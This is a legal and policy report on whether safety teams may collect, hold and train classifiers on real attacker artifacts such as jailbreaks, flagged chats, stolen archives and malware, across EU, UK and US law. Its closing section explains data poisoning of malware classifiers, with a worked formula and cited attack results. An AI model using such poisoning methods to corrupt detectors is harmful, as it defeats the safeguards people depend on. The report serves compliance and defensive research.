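The GDPR's exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public" does not cover data stolen in a hack, though people sometimes think it does. The exception depends on the person's own choice, and the victim of a hack did not choose to make the data public. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, cites the EU's top court and asks whether the person took clear and deliberate action to make the data public.

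Some attacker artifacts fall outside the GDPR because they don't identify anyone. These usually include byte counts from a malware file and jailbreak templates without account details. But a criminal group's chats can identify both its members and the victims they discuss, all of whom have data-protection rights. Members have these rights even under nicknames, if someone could work out who they are. The GDPR applies to all four uses of such material, because even a team that only wants to run a test has to download, store and read it.

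### Finding a lawful ground

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is rarely practical here, because attackers won't give it and the people in a stolen archive are hard to reach. Most teams will therefore rely on "legitimate interests". Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this ground, which the board finalised in November, a company must document before it starts that three conditions hold:

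1. The company or someone else has a legitimate interest.
2. The company needs the personal data to pursue that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh it.

A safety team can usually show a legitimate interest, which has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's 2024 opinion gives detecting fraud and improving threat detection as examples. Recital 49, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, also recognises network security as a legitimate interest, including stopping malicious code and unauthorised access. But it covers only what is "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the organisations it names include security providers and emergency response teams, but not chatbot companies. The recital fits a classifier for cyberattack requests fairly well but not one for chemical weapons requests, though preventing a chemical attack is plainly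 a legitimate interest anyway.

Necessity is harder to show, and the experiments comparing real with synthetic data can serve as legal evidence about it. The EDPB considers the use of personal data unnecessary if a company could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. Under the November guidelines, the alternative must reasonably work "just as effectively". The 2024 opinion also quotes an adviser to the EU's top court who thought in 2008 that an alternative only had to work adequately. He was discussing a German government database, but the difference between the two standards could decide a case in which synthetic data makes a classifier slightly worse.

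To show that it needs real attacks, a company would do better to compare them with synthetic ones on its own classifier than to cite SusFactor. SusFactor missed far more jailbreaks when it was trained without real bounty attacks, but a regulator could fairly object that nobody tried synthetic attacks in their place. The company also has to justify the amount of data it uses. If 32 real examples noticeably improve a probe, as they did in the experiment on high-stakes conversations, the company will struggle to explain why it needs 100,000.

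The evidence that real data is necessary is stronger for ordinary conversations than for attacks, at least for setting thresholds. Sheta and colleagues found that a threshold set on synthetic harmless chats can flag most real harmless chats. Even so, a company should consider data that people agreed to share, such as WildChat, before using its customers' conversations.

The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) advise companies to consider synthetic data before they collect anything, and afterwards to replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data where feasible. The guidelines concern generative models, so they apply to a classifier only by analogy, but the principle of collecting no more data than necessary applies to both.

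The last condition is a balancing test. The company has to consider how private the data is, what could happen to the people in it, and whether they would reasonably expect this use. Benefits to those people count in the company's favour. The company can also add safeguards, such as replacing names with fake ones, waiting before training so that people have time to object, or letting anyone opt out for any reason. But a safeguard counts only if the company didn't already have to provide it.

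### A new purpose or an unlawful source

If a company collected chats to answer its users' questions and later wants to train a classifier on them, it has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless it told users about the new purpose when it collected the data. *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, lists what to consider: the link between the purposes, what users would expect, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. Protecting the same service from misuse is fairly close to running it, but selling the chats to another company as a threat feed would be much harder to justify.

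The main problem with data from someone else's breach is its source rather than compatibility, because the company never had an original purpose of its own. The CNIL tells companies to check where a dataset came from and not to reuse one whose creation was "manifestly unlawful", giving a data leak as an example. A company can sometimes reuse a dataset with minor legal faults. Downloading leaked data may also be an offence in France.

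The CNIL wrote this guidance for companies that build AI training sets, and it doesn't settle whether a breach-alert service may hold stolen passwords. French guidance also isn't binding elsewhere in the EU. But the CNIL bases its position partly on the GDPR's general requirement that processing be lawful, which applies in every member state, so a team in another country shouldn't assume its own regulator would be more lenient. Italy has a separate rule that nobody may use data processed in breach of data-protection law.

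### Sensitive data and criminal offences

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using information about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and some other sensitive subjects unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests alone are not enough. The exceptions for research and for substantial public interest depend on other EU or national laws.

The prohibition on using sensitive data can cover a whole archive. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, one sensitive item is enough to prohibit using the whole set, unless an exception applies. Almost any large collection of emails or chats contains sensitive data, such as a mention of someone's medical problem.

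Regulators have been somewhat more practical about accidental collection. According to *Development of an AI system*, a summary of French web-scraping guidance by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company that unintentionally collects a few sensitive items despite taking precautions isn't automatically breaking the law, but it must delete them once it notices. This could help a team that finds a diagnosis in a flagged chat, but it won't help one that downloads a hospital's stolen records, because that team knows what is in them.

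Article 10 separately restricts the use of data about criminal offences. A company generally needs permission in EU or national law to use this data, and those laws differ. The chats of a ransomware group clearly fall under the article if they identify members and describe their crimes. It is less clear whether a company's own safety labels do. A prompt asking how to break into a network doesn't prove that anyone committed an offence, but a record that a named customer attempted a cyberattack might well qualify. For training, the company can reduce this risk by keeping the prompt and its label and removing the link to the account.

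### Notice and research

A company that gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned normally has to tell that person, usually within a month. It can skip individual notices if they are impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information the notices would have contained. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants companies to interpret this exception strictly. It can apply to a stolen archive with no contact details, but a company can't withhold notices merely because the people who received them would object.

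The exception for disproportionate effort doesn't cover data that a company collects directly from its own users. The company has to tell them how it will use the data when it collects it, which is one reason to decide early whether to train on flagged chats.

The rules on scientific research are less strict. The CNIL presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data, provided that the project follows the rest of the GDPR and doesn't lead to decisions about the people whose data it uses. Research can be commercial, but it must aim to produce new knowledge. A study of how jailbreaks change over time would probably qualify, but routine retraining of a product probably wouldn't. The CNIL also says that training a model doesn't count as producing statistics.

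A company can't freely train its product on stolen data just because the data was first used in a research project, even one run by a university partner. The exemptions for research don't cover this later use. Unless the company anonymises the data, it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, find a lawful ground and inform the people concerned.

### Chats flagged on a company's own service

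A developer has a much better legal position with its own flagged chats, because it can tell users about the practice in advance and give them a way to object. But according to the EDPB, mentioning the practice in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean users expect it. Many flagged chats are also false alarms, so the people affected include students and security professionals who did nothing wrong.

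Anthropic is unusually clear in its consumer terms that it may train safeguards models on flagged chats, even if the user has opted out of ordinary training. It keeps these chats for up to two years.

OpenAI's 2025 privacy policy listed preventing misuse and improving its models as separate purposes, so opting out of model training didn't necessarily rule out safety uses. The company normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, but could keep them longer for security or legal reasons. Under its 2025 terms for the Gemini chatbot, Google kept chats for up to 72 hours even when users had switched off their activity history. It kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account. Neither company was as explicit as Anthropic about whether an opt-out covered training safety classifiers.

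An opt-out from training can be lawful even if it doesn't cover safety training. When a company relies on legitimate interests, people have a right to object for reasons relating to their own situation, but the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. Without that exception, someone who had just tried a new jailbreak could stop the company from learning from it. A person whose harmless chat about an illness was flagged by mistake has a much stronger objection, and the company should normally remove that chat.

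The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long a company can keep flagged chats, but the company has to justify the period it chooses. A team that retrains its classifier every month may need last year's attacks so that the classifier still detects them, but it has less reason to keep last year's false alarms with their account details.

### One classifier, two sources of data

Suppose a company in Dublin runs a chatbot and wants a better classifier for cyberattack requests. It has 5,000 flagged chats from its own service, and it tells users on its sign-up page that it may train safety systems on such chats. Thieves have published two million chats from a rival chatbot, some of which contain attack requests the company has never seen.

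| Condition | The company's flagged chats | The rival's stolen chats |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest | Preventing computer break-ins | The same |
| Necessity | Plausible, if synthetic attacks leave a measurable gap | Weak, because less intrusive sources exist |
| Balance | Users know about the monitoring and can object | Users don't know, and another copy puts them at risk |

To test necessity, the company trains one version of the classifier on synthetic attacks alone. This version misses 20% of recent attacks. Adding 2,000 of the flagged chats to the training data reduces this to 12% at the same false positive rate, and adding the other 3,000 makes no difference. This is good evidence that the company needs about 2,000 chats, but it doesn't show that the company needs the rest. If the company also removes names, limits access and deletes sensitive details it finds, it should have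 a decent case on the balancing test.

The stolen chats serve the same interest, and might even improve the classifier more. But to use them, the company would have to show that it couldn't do about as well by running a bounty for new jailbreaks, hiring red-teamers, or asking the rival to describe the attacks it sees. It would still have to weigh the interests of the rival's users, who had no relationship with the company, no reason to expect it to read their conversations, and no way to object to a use they don't know about. The archive also came from an obvious crime and almost certainly contains sensitive data, so passing this balancing test wouldn't be enough to make its use lawful.

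A start-up with no users would have a slightly better argument on necessity, but it could still buy or commission attacks. A company that can't collect data lawfully doesn't gain a right under the GDPR to use a stolen copy.

### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

If a company deletes the data after training and keeps only the classifier, whether the GDPR still applies depends on whether the classifier contains personal data. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data by querying it, is insignificant for every person in the training set. When assessing that chance, companies have to consider all the methods someone is reasonably likely to use.

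This should be easier to show for a classifier that returns a score than for a chatbot, since nobody can ask the classifier to recite a message. But models are often more confident about examples they trained on, so an attacker who already has a message may be able to use its score to work out whether it was in the training set. The board lists this attack, called membership inference, among those that companies should test for, though passing the tests is evidence only against the attacks that the company tried.

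It also matters who can access the model. Publishing a classifier lets anyone examine its parameters, while keeping it on an internal server exposes much less. Even then, the board wants the company to consider what would happen if the model leaked. The company also has to document its tests, because a regulator that can't confirm a claim of anonymity may conclude that the company has failed to meet its obligations.

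### What happens if the training was unlawful

A national regulator can fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. If deleting only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Retraining will be far easier for a company that records which data went into each version of its classifier.

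How the original violation affects later use of the model depends on whether personal data remains in it. If it does, and the same company uses the model, the EDPB advises regulators to decide case by case whether the violation makes that use unlawful too. The violation counts against the company in any new balancing test.

Another company that buys the model has to make its own checks, including on whether the training data came from a breach, because it can't safely assume that the seller did. The checks should be more thorough when using the model would pose a greater risk to the people in the training data.

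If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect its later use. Regulators can still punish the original training, though, and can order the model deleted. A company that trained on stolen data and planned to anonymise the model afterwards would be taking a considerable risk with its product.

### What is changing in the EU and the UK

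In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the proposal would recognise developing and running AI as a possible legitimate interest, but keep the necessity and balancing tests. It would also give people an unconditional right to object. That right would be awkward for a safety classifier, because attackers could use it to withdraw their own prompts.

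Member states rejected the new article in an April 2026 draft (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*) but restored it in the negotiating position they agreed in October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that their version keeps the balancing test and refers to the existing, conditional right to object. But the privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* that, under the same text, AI companies' interests would automatically prevail and the added safeguards only repeat existing duties.

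The October text would also make an exception for companies that find leftover sensitive data in a training set. They would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception covers only data collected incidentally, so it wouldn't cover a deliberate download of stolen medical records. It may not cover flagged chats either. A draft described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* excluded data collected through prompts, and a final law with that limit would be much less useful to chatbot companies.

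Another change could make attack data easier to share. Member states kept the current definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but added rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. KIberblick reports that such data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A company could then face fewer obligations when it receives coded attack logs from a rival. Free text is a difficulty because people often identify themselves in what they write.

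None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states, so teams should plan around the existing GDPR.

The UK has already changed its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes detecting and preventing crime. A company relying on one of these can skip the balancing test, though it must still show that it needs the data. A classifier that blocks fraud or cyberattacks could plausibly qualify. The Act also confirms that scientific research can be commercial and privately funded.

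These changes help more with flagged chats than with stolen archives. The stricter rules on sensitive and criminal-offence data still apply, and the use must still be lawful in general. A British company might no longer have to weigh its interests against those of a rival's customers, but it would still have to explain why it needed their stolen chats when it could have commissioned similar ones.

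### US orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has repeatedly ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

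A 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, is closer to an AI developer's situation. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission.

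These orders depend on where a model came from. Everalbum couldn't have kept its models by showing that nobody could extract a face from them, whereas under the EDPB's opinion, later use of an anonymous model can fall outside the GDPR. But the Everalbum and Kurbo orders were settlements, which don't bind other companies, and all three cases concerned how a company had obtained or handled people's data. None of them establishes what the FTC would do about a safety classifier trained on an archive that someone else stole.

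In the US, the clearest risk of training on flagged chats is breaking a promise to users. If a company tells users that opting out keeps their chats out of all training, then trains a classifier on the flagged ones, the FTC could call that deceptive. The company can avoid this by stating the exception plainly next to the opt-out. It should also keep flagged chats out of its main model's training data, because retraining a small classifier after a deletion order would cost far less than replacing the main model.

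## What is it a crime to hold or buy?

Criminal law can prohibit possessing or buying malware, secrets and images. For most attacker artifacts and stolen data, whether a team commits a crime depends largely on what it intends to do with them. A defensive purpose protects the team less if it holds trade secrets or classified documents, and hardly at all if it holds images of child sexual abuse.

### Malware and hacking tools

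Jailbreak prompts are among the least restricted attacker artifacts. The US, the UK and Germany have no general law against holding one, though some jailbreak transcripts contain material that is illegal for another reason, such as advice on abusing children.

Live malware is also usually legal to hold for defensive work. In the US, buying it without criminal intent generally isn't a federal crime, according to the Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020). The main provision in the UK is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and in Germany it is section 202c of the Criminal Code.

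| Country | What is an offence | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| US (federal law) | Selling malware to support a crime; possessing software designed mainly to intercept communications secretly | Yes for selling. For interception software, it is enough to have reason to know what the software is for |
| UK | Obtaining a tool to commit a computer crime; supplying one that somebody is likely to use for that | Yes for obtaining. For supplying, it is enough to believe that criminal use is likely |
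| Germany | Making, obtaining or sharing a program whose purpose is to break into computers or intercept data | Yes, the person must be preparing such an offence |

None of these laws exempts research as such, but a team that obtains malware only to build a detector normally lacks the criminal intent they require. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this view in 2009, when it refused to hear several complaints, including one from the head of a security company. It said that the German law doesn't cover tools with both lawful and criminal uses, and that someone who gets real malware to test systems with the owners' permission isn't preparing a crime.

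The US rule on interception software is a bigger problem for malware researchers, because spyware and some banking trojans secretly record communications. The Justice Department advises anyone who wants to buy such malware to coordinate with law enforcement first. No court appears to have ruled on whether the rule covers disarmed samples like those in the Sophos and ReversingLabs dataset.

In the UK, sharing malware is riskier than holding it, because a team that posts live samples for anyone to download may well believe somebody will misuse them. The UK offence covers data as well as programs, so it could also apply to a prompt injection written to make an AI agent hand over private files, though no UK court seems to have considered this.

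The way a team obtains malware can also be illegal. Breaking into a criminal's server to copy malware can violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and UK and German law also prohibit unauthorised access. These laws have no general exception for computers that belong to criminals.

### Stolen passwords and databases

The Justice Department wrote its 2020 guidance for security companies that watch online forums where criminals trade stolen data. The guidance covers only US federal criminal law and doesn't bind the courts, but it shows how prosecutors are likely to view different activities.

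Reading and saving messages that people post openly on a forum carries practically no risk of prosecution if the researcher got access legitimately. Using a made-up identity is generally fine, but impersonating a real person can be illegal. Asking general questions adds a little risk, and appearing to ask someone to commit a crime adds much more. The greatest risk comes from helping other members. Some forums require newcomers to supply stolen data or malware to prove they are criminals, and a researcher who does so may be aiding a crime.

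For purchases, the department assumes that the buyer is either a company buying back its own stolen data or a security firm acting with the owner's permission. Prosecutors haven't typically charged such buyers. Most of the relevant US offences require intent to use the data unlawfully, for instance to commit fraud. Knowingly buying someone else's data without permission is more likely to bring an investigation.

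The department also says that a buyer who finds other companies' data in the files should isolate it, stop reading or using it, and promptly contact law enforcement or the owner. A team that instead trained a classifier on the data would lose the clearest evidence of its good intentions, though the training wouldn't by itself prove a crime.

Under section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation that controlled it, even without a criminal purpose. The penalty is a fine. A defendant can argue that the act was necessary to prevent or detect crime, or was justified in the public interest. A breach-alert service could plausibly use either defence, but a company training a general classifier would find it harder to show that it needed the stolen data.

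Germany has a specific offence of handling stolen data, section 202d of the Criminal Code, with a maximum sentence of three years. It applies to someone who obtains or passes on data that another person acquired illegally, intending to enrich or harm somebody. It excludes generally accessible data, which may include an archive that anyone can download but probably doesn't include one on sale in a private forum.

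A company that hopes to profit from a classifier might meet the enrichment condition. The German law exempts acts done only to fulfil lawful official or professional duties, but no court appears to have decided whether training a commercial product qualifies.

Holding a password list is also different from trying the passwords. In all three countries, logging in to a stranger's account to test whether a leaked password still works can be a crime, even if the researcher changes nothing. Google's breach alerts avoid this because the account holder's own device starts the check.

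### Should anyone pay for breached data?

Paying for stolen data adds the risk of breaking sanctions, which prohibit transactions with people and groups a government has listed. In the US, criminal prosecution requires a wilful violation, which is hard to prove if the seller used a false name. But the US Treasury can impose a civil penalty on a buyer who didn't know the seller was listed. The UK has had a similar civil rule since 2022. Buying from a group the US has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation is a crime if the buyer knows who the seller is, even if the buyer doesn't support the group's aims.

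A safety team might realistically want an archive that carries this risk. In 2023, the US and the UK sanctioned 18 people linked to Trickbot, a criminal group that shared members with Conti, the group whose chats leaked. A company that paid an anonymous former member for more chats could break sanctions without knowing it. Checking the official sanctions lists doesn't help much when the seller uses a pseudonym.

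Some people in the security industry object to these purchases even when they are legal. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, argues that a security company paying for stolen data is no different from a hacker buying it. He says those who justify it rely entirely on their good intent, which "doesn't do anything to de-incentivize the market for stolen data". The pseudonymous blogger Dissent agrees in *Buying Breached Data* (2021), and objects even when a firm buys a victim's data back on the victim's behalf. Dissent also considers it unethical to download stolen data for free and then charge people for access.

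In *Uncle Sam Provides Helpful Guidance on Threat Intelligence* (2020), by contrast, Recorded Future welcomed the US guidance as validation of its approach. The company has a commercial interest because it sells threat intelligence, and the guidance explicitly gives nobody any legal rights. But the Justice Department does describe real benefits. A company that sees what criminals took may discover a breach it had missed and stop further losses, and a security firm can use the data to warn others.

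The department also lists reasons to doubt that a purchase will work. The seller may take the money and send nothing, keep selling copies, use the money for more crimes, or hide malware in the files.

Hunt's objection seems right about the seller's incentives, since a criminal earns the same amount whatever the buyer intends. Whether the benefit outweighs that incentive depends on how much the buyer needs those particular files. A company trying to find out which of its customers' records are for sale needs them. A team looking for training examples can usually get others, so it has a much weaker case for paying criminals.

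### Trade secrets and copyright

A stolen archive can contain trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Under US federal law, it can be a crime to receive or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen. Prosecutors must also show that the person intended to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Buying a stolen trade secret by accident isn't a crime. The owner can also sue in civil court.

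A rival's private collection of labelled jailbreaks could well qualify as a trade secret. 0DIN, for example, charges for its full jailbreak prompts, which would be worth less if they leaked. Improving safety would not excuse a company that knowingly trained a competing classifier on a stolen copy, because the company would also be profiting at the owner's expense.

Copyright disputes mostly lead to civil claims, but the sums can be very large. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, ruled separately on how the company had obtained the books and how it had used them. He held that training the models was fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. He held that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but that downloading more than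 seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.

Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, took a different approach in *Kadrey v. Meta*, holding that Meta's downloading of pirated books had to be considered in light of its purpose, which was training. Neither decision binds other courts.

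Both cases concern books and large language models, and no court appears to have ruled on a safety classifier trained on a leaked archive. Under Alsup's reasoning, though, a company's training could be lawful and the company could still be liable for the copies it downloaded and kept. Deleting the archive afterwards wouldn't undo the original copying. Conti's members are unlikely to sue over their chats, but customers whose messages appear in a stolen support archive might.

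In the EU, including Germany, the copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover only works that the company can access lawfully. The UK's exception has the same condition and is limited to non-commercial research. A stolen archive probably fails the lawful-access condition in all these places, even if it is easy to find online.

### Classified and terrorist material

Publishing a secret document doesn't declassify it, as Thomas and colleagues point out. The US Espionage Act can make it a crime to deliberately keep national-defence information without authorisation and fail to return it, if the holder has reason to believe it could harm the US or help a foreign country. The Act has no exception for research. Prosecutors have mostly charged people who had access through their work, but in 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose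 such information.

The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain or keep protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The offence also requires a link to a foreign power, so a classifier team is unlikely to commit it by accident.

Nuclear weapons are unusual because synthetic data may be restricted too. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design regardless of who produced it. A company that had a model write accurate, detailed design answers as training examples could therefore create restricted data without seeing a classified document. It is still unclear whether the government can enforce this against privately created information. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb,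 but the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. Anthropic avoided this problem with its nuclear classifier by working from warning signs that its staff could lawfully read.

Terrorist material is a more likely problem for a UK team. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A transcript in which a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb could qualify. The offence doesn't require a terrorist purpose, but having a reasonable excuse is a defence, and this expressly includes academic research. A company would have to argue that safety work is also a reasonable excuse, and no court appears to have decided this for a team building classifiers. Thomas and colleagues add that failing to report terrorist activity discovered during research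 may be an offence.

US law is more permissive about possession. Sharing bomb-making instructions is a federal crime if the person sharing them intends them to help with a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans to use them for one.

### Child sexual abuse images in the US

US federal law prohibits knowingly receiving or possessing child sexual abuse material, or intentionally viewing it online, with no exception for research. A person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a defence, but that defence would not cover building a training set.

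Online services that find such images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports. Since 2024, they have also had to preserve the reported material for a year. They may keep it longer to help prevent the online exploitation of children. A company might argue that this permission lets it train a detector on the images it has reported, but no court seems to have ruled on that. The provision doesn't give the company a right to collect other images.

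Synthetic images don't solve the problem, because federal law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A separate law covers obscene drawings and computer images of children. It would therefore be a crime to produce these images with Anthropic's method of having an unrestricted model write attack examples. Red-teaming an image generator carries the same legal risk, since a successful attack creates the illegal image.

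Prosecutors accused a man of using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce realistic abuse images of children, as Lee (2026) explains in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his case that the First Amendment's free speech protection covers private possession of AI-generated abuse images if they depict no real person and never leave the home, according to Gullon-Scott (2026) in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*. Judge Lee invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the older decisions behind this result.

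The ruling gives AI developers very little protection. A company's servers aren't a private home, and the trial judge had let the charges for producing and distributing the images go ahead. A tester also can't easily be sure that a generated face doesn't belong to a real child.

### How companies detect images they can't hold

Hash matching is the main substitute for a training set. A charity or police force with legal authority to hold the images calculates a hash of each one and shares only the hashes. A company calculates the hash of every image on its service and looks for matches. Some hashes depend on how the image looks, so they still match after somebody resizes it. US law allows NCMEC to give online services hashes from reports, but not the images.

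The UK's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes abuse images, offers small businesses a hash-matching tool called *Image Intercept*. The UK police database holds millions of files, and officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. UK rules will require pornography sites to use hash matching for abuse images and other platforms to use it for terrorist material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026).

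AI developers can also use hashes to clean their training data. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University searched for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images. He sent suspicious links to a hash-matching service instead of viewing the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped him confirm more than 1,000 abuse images.

Hash matching recognises only images that someone has already catalogued, so it misses almost everything an image generator produces. The UK's new rules would also require large platforms to look for previously unseen images in content that users share publicly. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

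A company can use lawful images to build a detector for unseen abuse images. It trains one model to recognise adult pornography and another to estimate age from ordinary photographs, then flags images that the first classifies as pornographic and the second as showing a child. If, for example, each model missed 10% of abuse images and their mistakes were independent, the pair would miss 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The real rate could be much higher, because abuse images may differ from anything either model was trained on.

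Reliable public error rates for detectors built this way are scarce, partly because their developers can't lawfully hold the test images. Someone with legal access has to run the test. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira et al., 2022) demonstrated a similar arrangement with a collection of over 2,000 images, some of them abuse images, that researchers had assembled with Brazil's Federal Police. Software measured features of the images, such as the objects in them, and released only aggregate statistics. A company could learn its detector's miss rate in the same way, without receiving any images.

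A classifier for written requests is easier to build. The US definition of child sexual abuse material covers only visual depictions, so a team can generally train on text that asks for such images. The UK is stricter. Possessing written advice on sexually abusing children is an offence there unless the person has a legitimate reason or another defence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will extend the offence to advice on creating abuse images once that part is in force. A jailbreak that makes an image generator produce them could then count as such advice, so a UK team would need to document why it was keeping one.

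### The UK's plan for authorised testing

UK law treats realistic AI-generated abuse images much like photographs. Someone charged with possessing one can argue that they had a legitimate reason, which might include genuine research. That defence doesn't apply to making an image, and English courts count downloading an image as making it. A separate defence covers making an image when this is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a company would have to prove that defence after being charged.

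Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies that want to test whether a model can produce abuse images are legally blocked or face significant legal risk. He also warned during the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) that testers could be prosecuted for images they created.

Under section 111 of the Act, ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence for testing whether a system can create illegal material, or whether somebody has adapted it to do so. The defence can also cover tests for grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. They could authorise AI developers as well as charities such as the IWF, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse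 images at source*. They also plan to have a group of experts oversee the work, to prevent images from leaking and to support researchers (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*, 2025).

The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers must make regulations, get Parliament's approval and authorise each tester before the new defence applies. They don't appear to have made any regulations yet, so UK developers apparently still can't rely on it.

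The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Ministers had not set a start date for the offence by late August. Once it is in force, a safety team that fine-tuned a model to produce synthetic abuse images for a detector could commit this offence as well as the existing one of making the images.

Authorised testing may not cover training a detector either. The Act defines it as work done in the course of testing a system's ability to create illegal material, or in connection with such testing, and training a detector is a different activity. A developer that wanted to train on the images from an authorised test would need the regulations to permit it clearly, and it isn't obvious that the Act lets ministers make such regulations.

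## How can real artifacts be handled without causing new harm?

Even if a team holds an attacker artifact lawfully, attackers may have planted it to corrupt a classifier trained on it, and a leak can harm the people it mentions. The risks change as the team collects, stores, trains on, shares and eventually deletes the artifact.

### Attackers can poison the training data

Poisoning a model means planting examples in its training data that cause it to make errors. This can work with a tiny share of the data, because how a classifier labels a file depends mostly on the training examples that resemble it.

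Suppose a training set contains *n* files that closely resemble one piece of malware and carry the label "malicious", and an attacker adds *m* similar files with the label "harmless". If the classifier can't tell them apart, it has to give them all the same estimate *p* of the probability that they are malicious. Its total penalty on these files, −*n* log *p* − *m* log(1 − *p*), is lowest when

*p* = *n* / (*n* + *m*).

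With 20 correct labels and 600 false ones, *p* is 20/620, or about 3%, so the malware gets through. The 600 false labels make up only 0.06% of a training set of a million files, and the detector works much as before on everything else.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on this scale, in which poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data for each target. Many developers take their labels from antivirus products, and a small change to a file can reverse an antivirus verdict while barely changing what a machine-learning detector measures. The researchers targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs and used 13 antivirus products to label the training data for eight detectors. The poisoned detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average, but their F1 scores on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The attack still succeeded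 82% of the time against the most effective of six defences.

The attack only works if a developer collects the planted files and trusts their labels. In the experiment, all 13 products gave the wrong label. That would be harder to arrange on VirusTotal, which uses about 70 products. When Yang and colleagues submitted altered files there, enough products flagged harmless programs as malicious to pass the usual thresholds. Many products also stopped flagging the altered malware, but the researchers describe this only as a potential risk. Getting a harmless program blocked therefore looks easier than getting malware accepted.

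The same crafted files can be useful if their labels are right. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) treats evasive malware as extra training data for the detector when it is labelled correctly, and as poison when it is labelled "harmless". Waiting before labelling a file, as EMBER2024 does, gives antivirus companies time to correct their verdicts, but it also delays training the detector on new malware.

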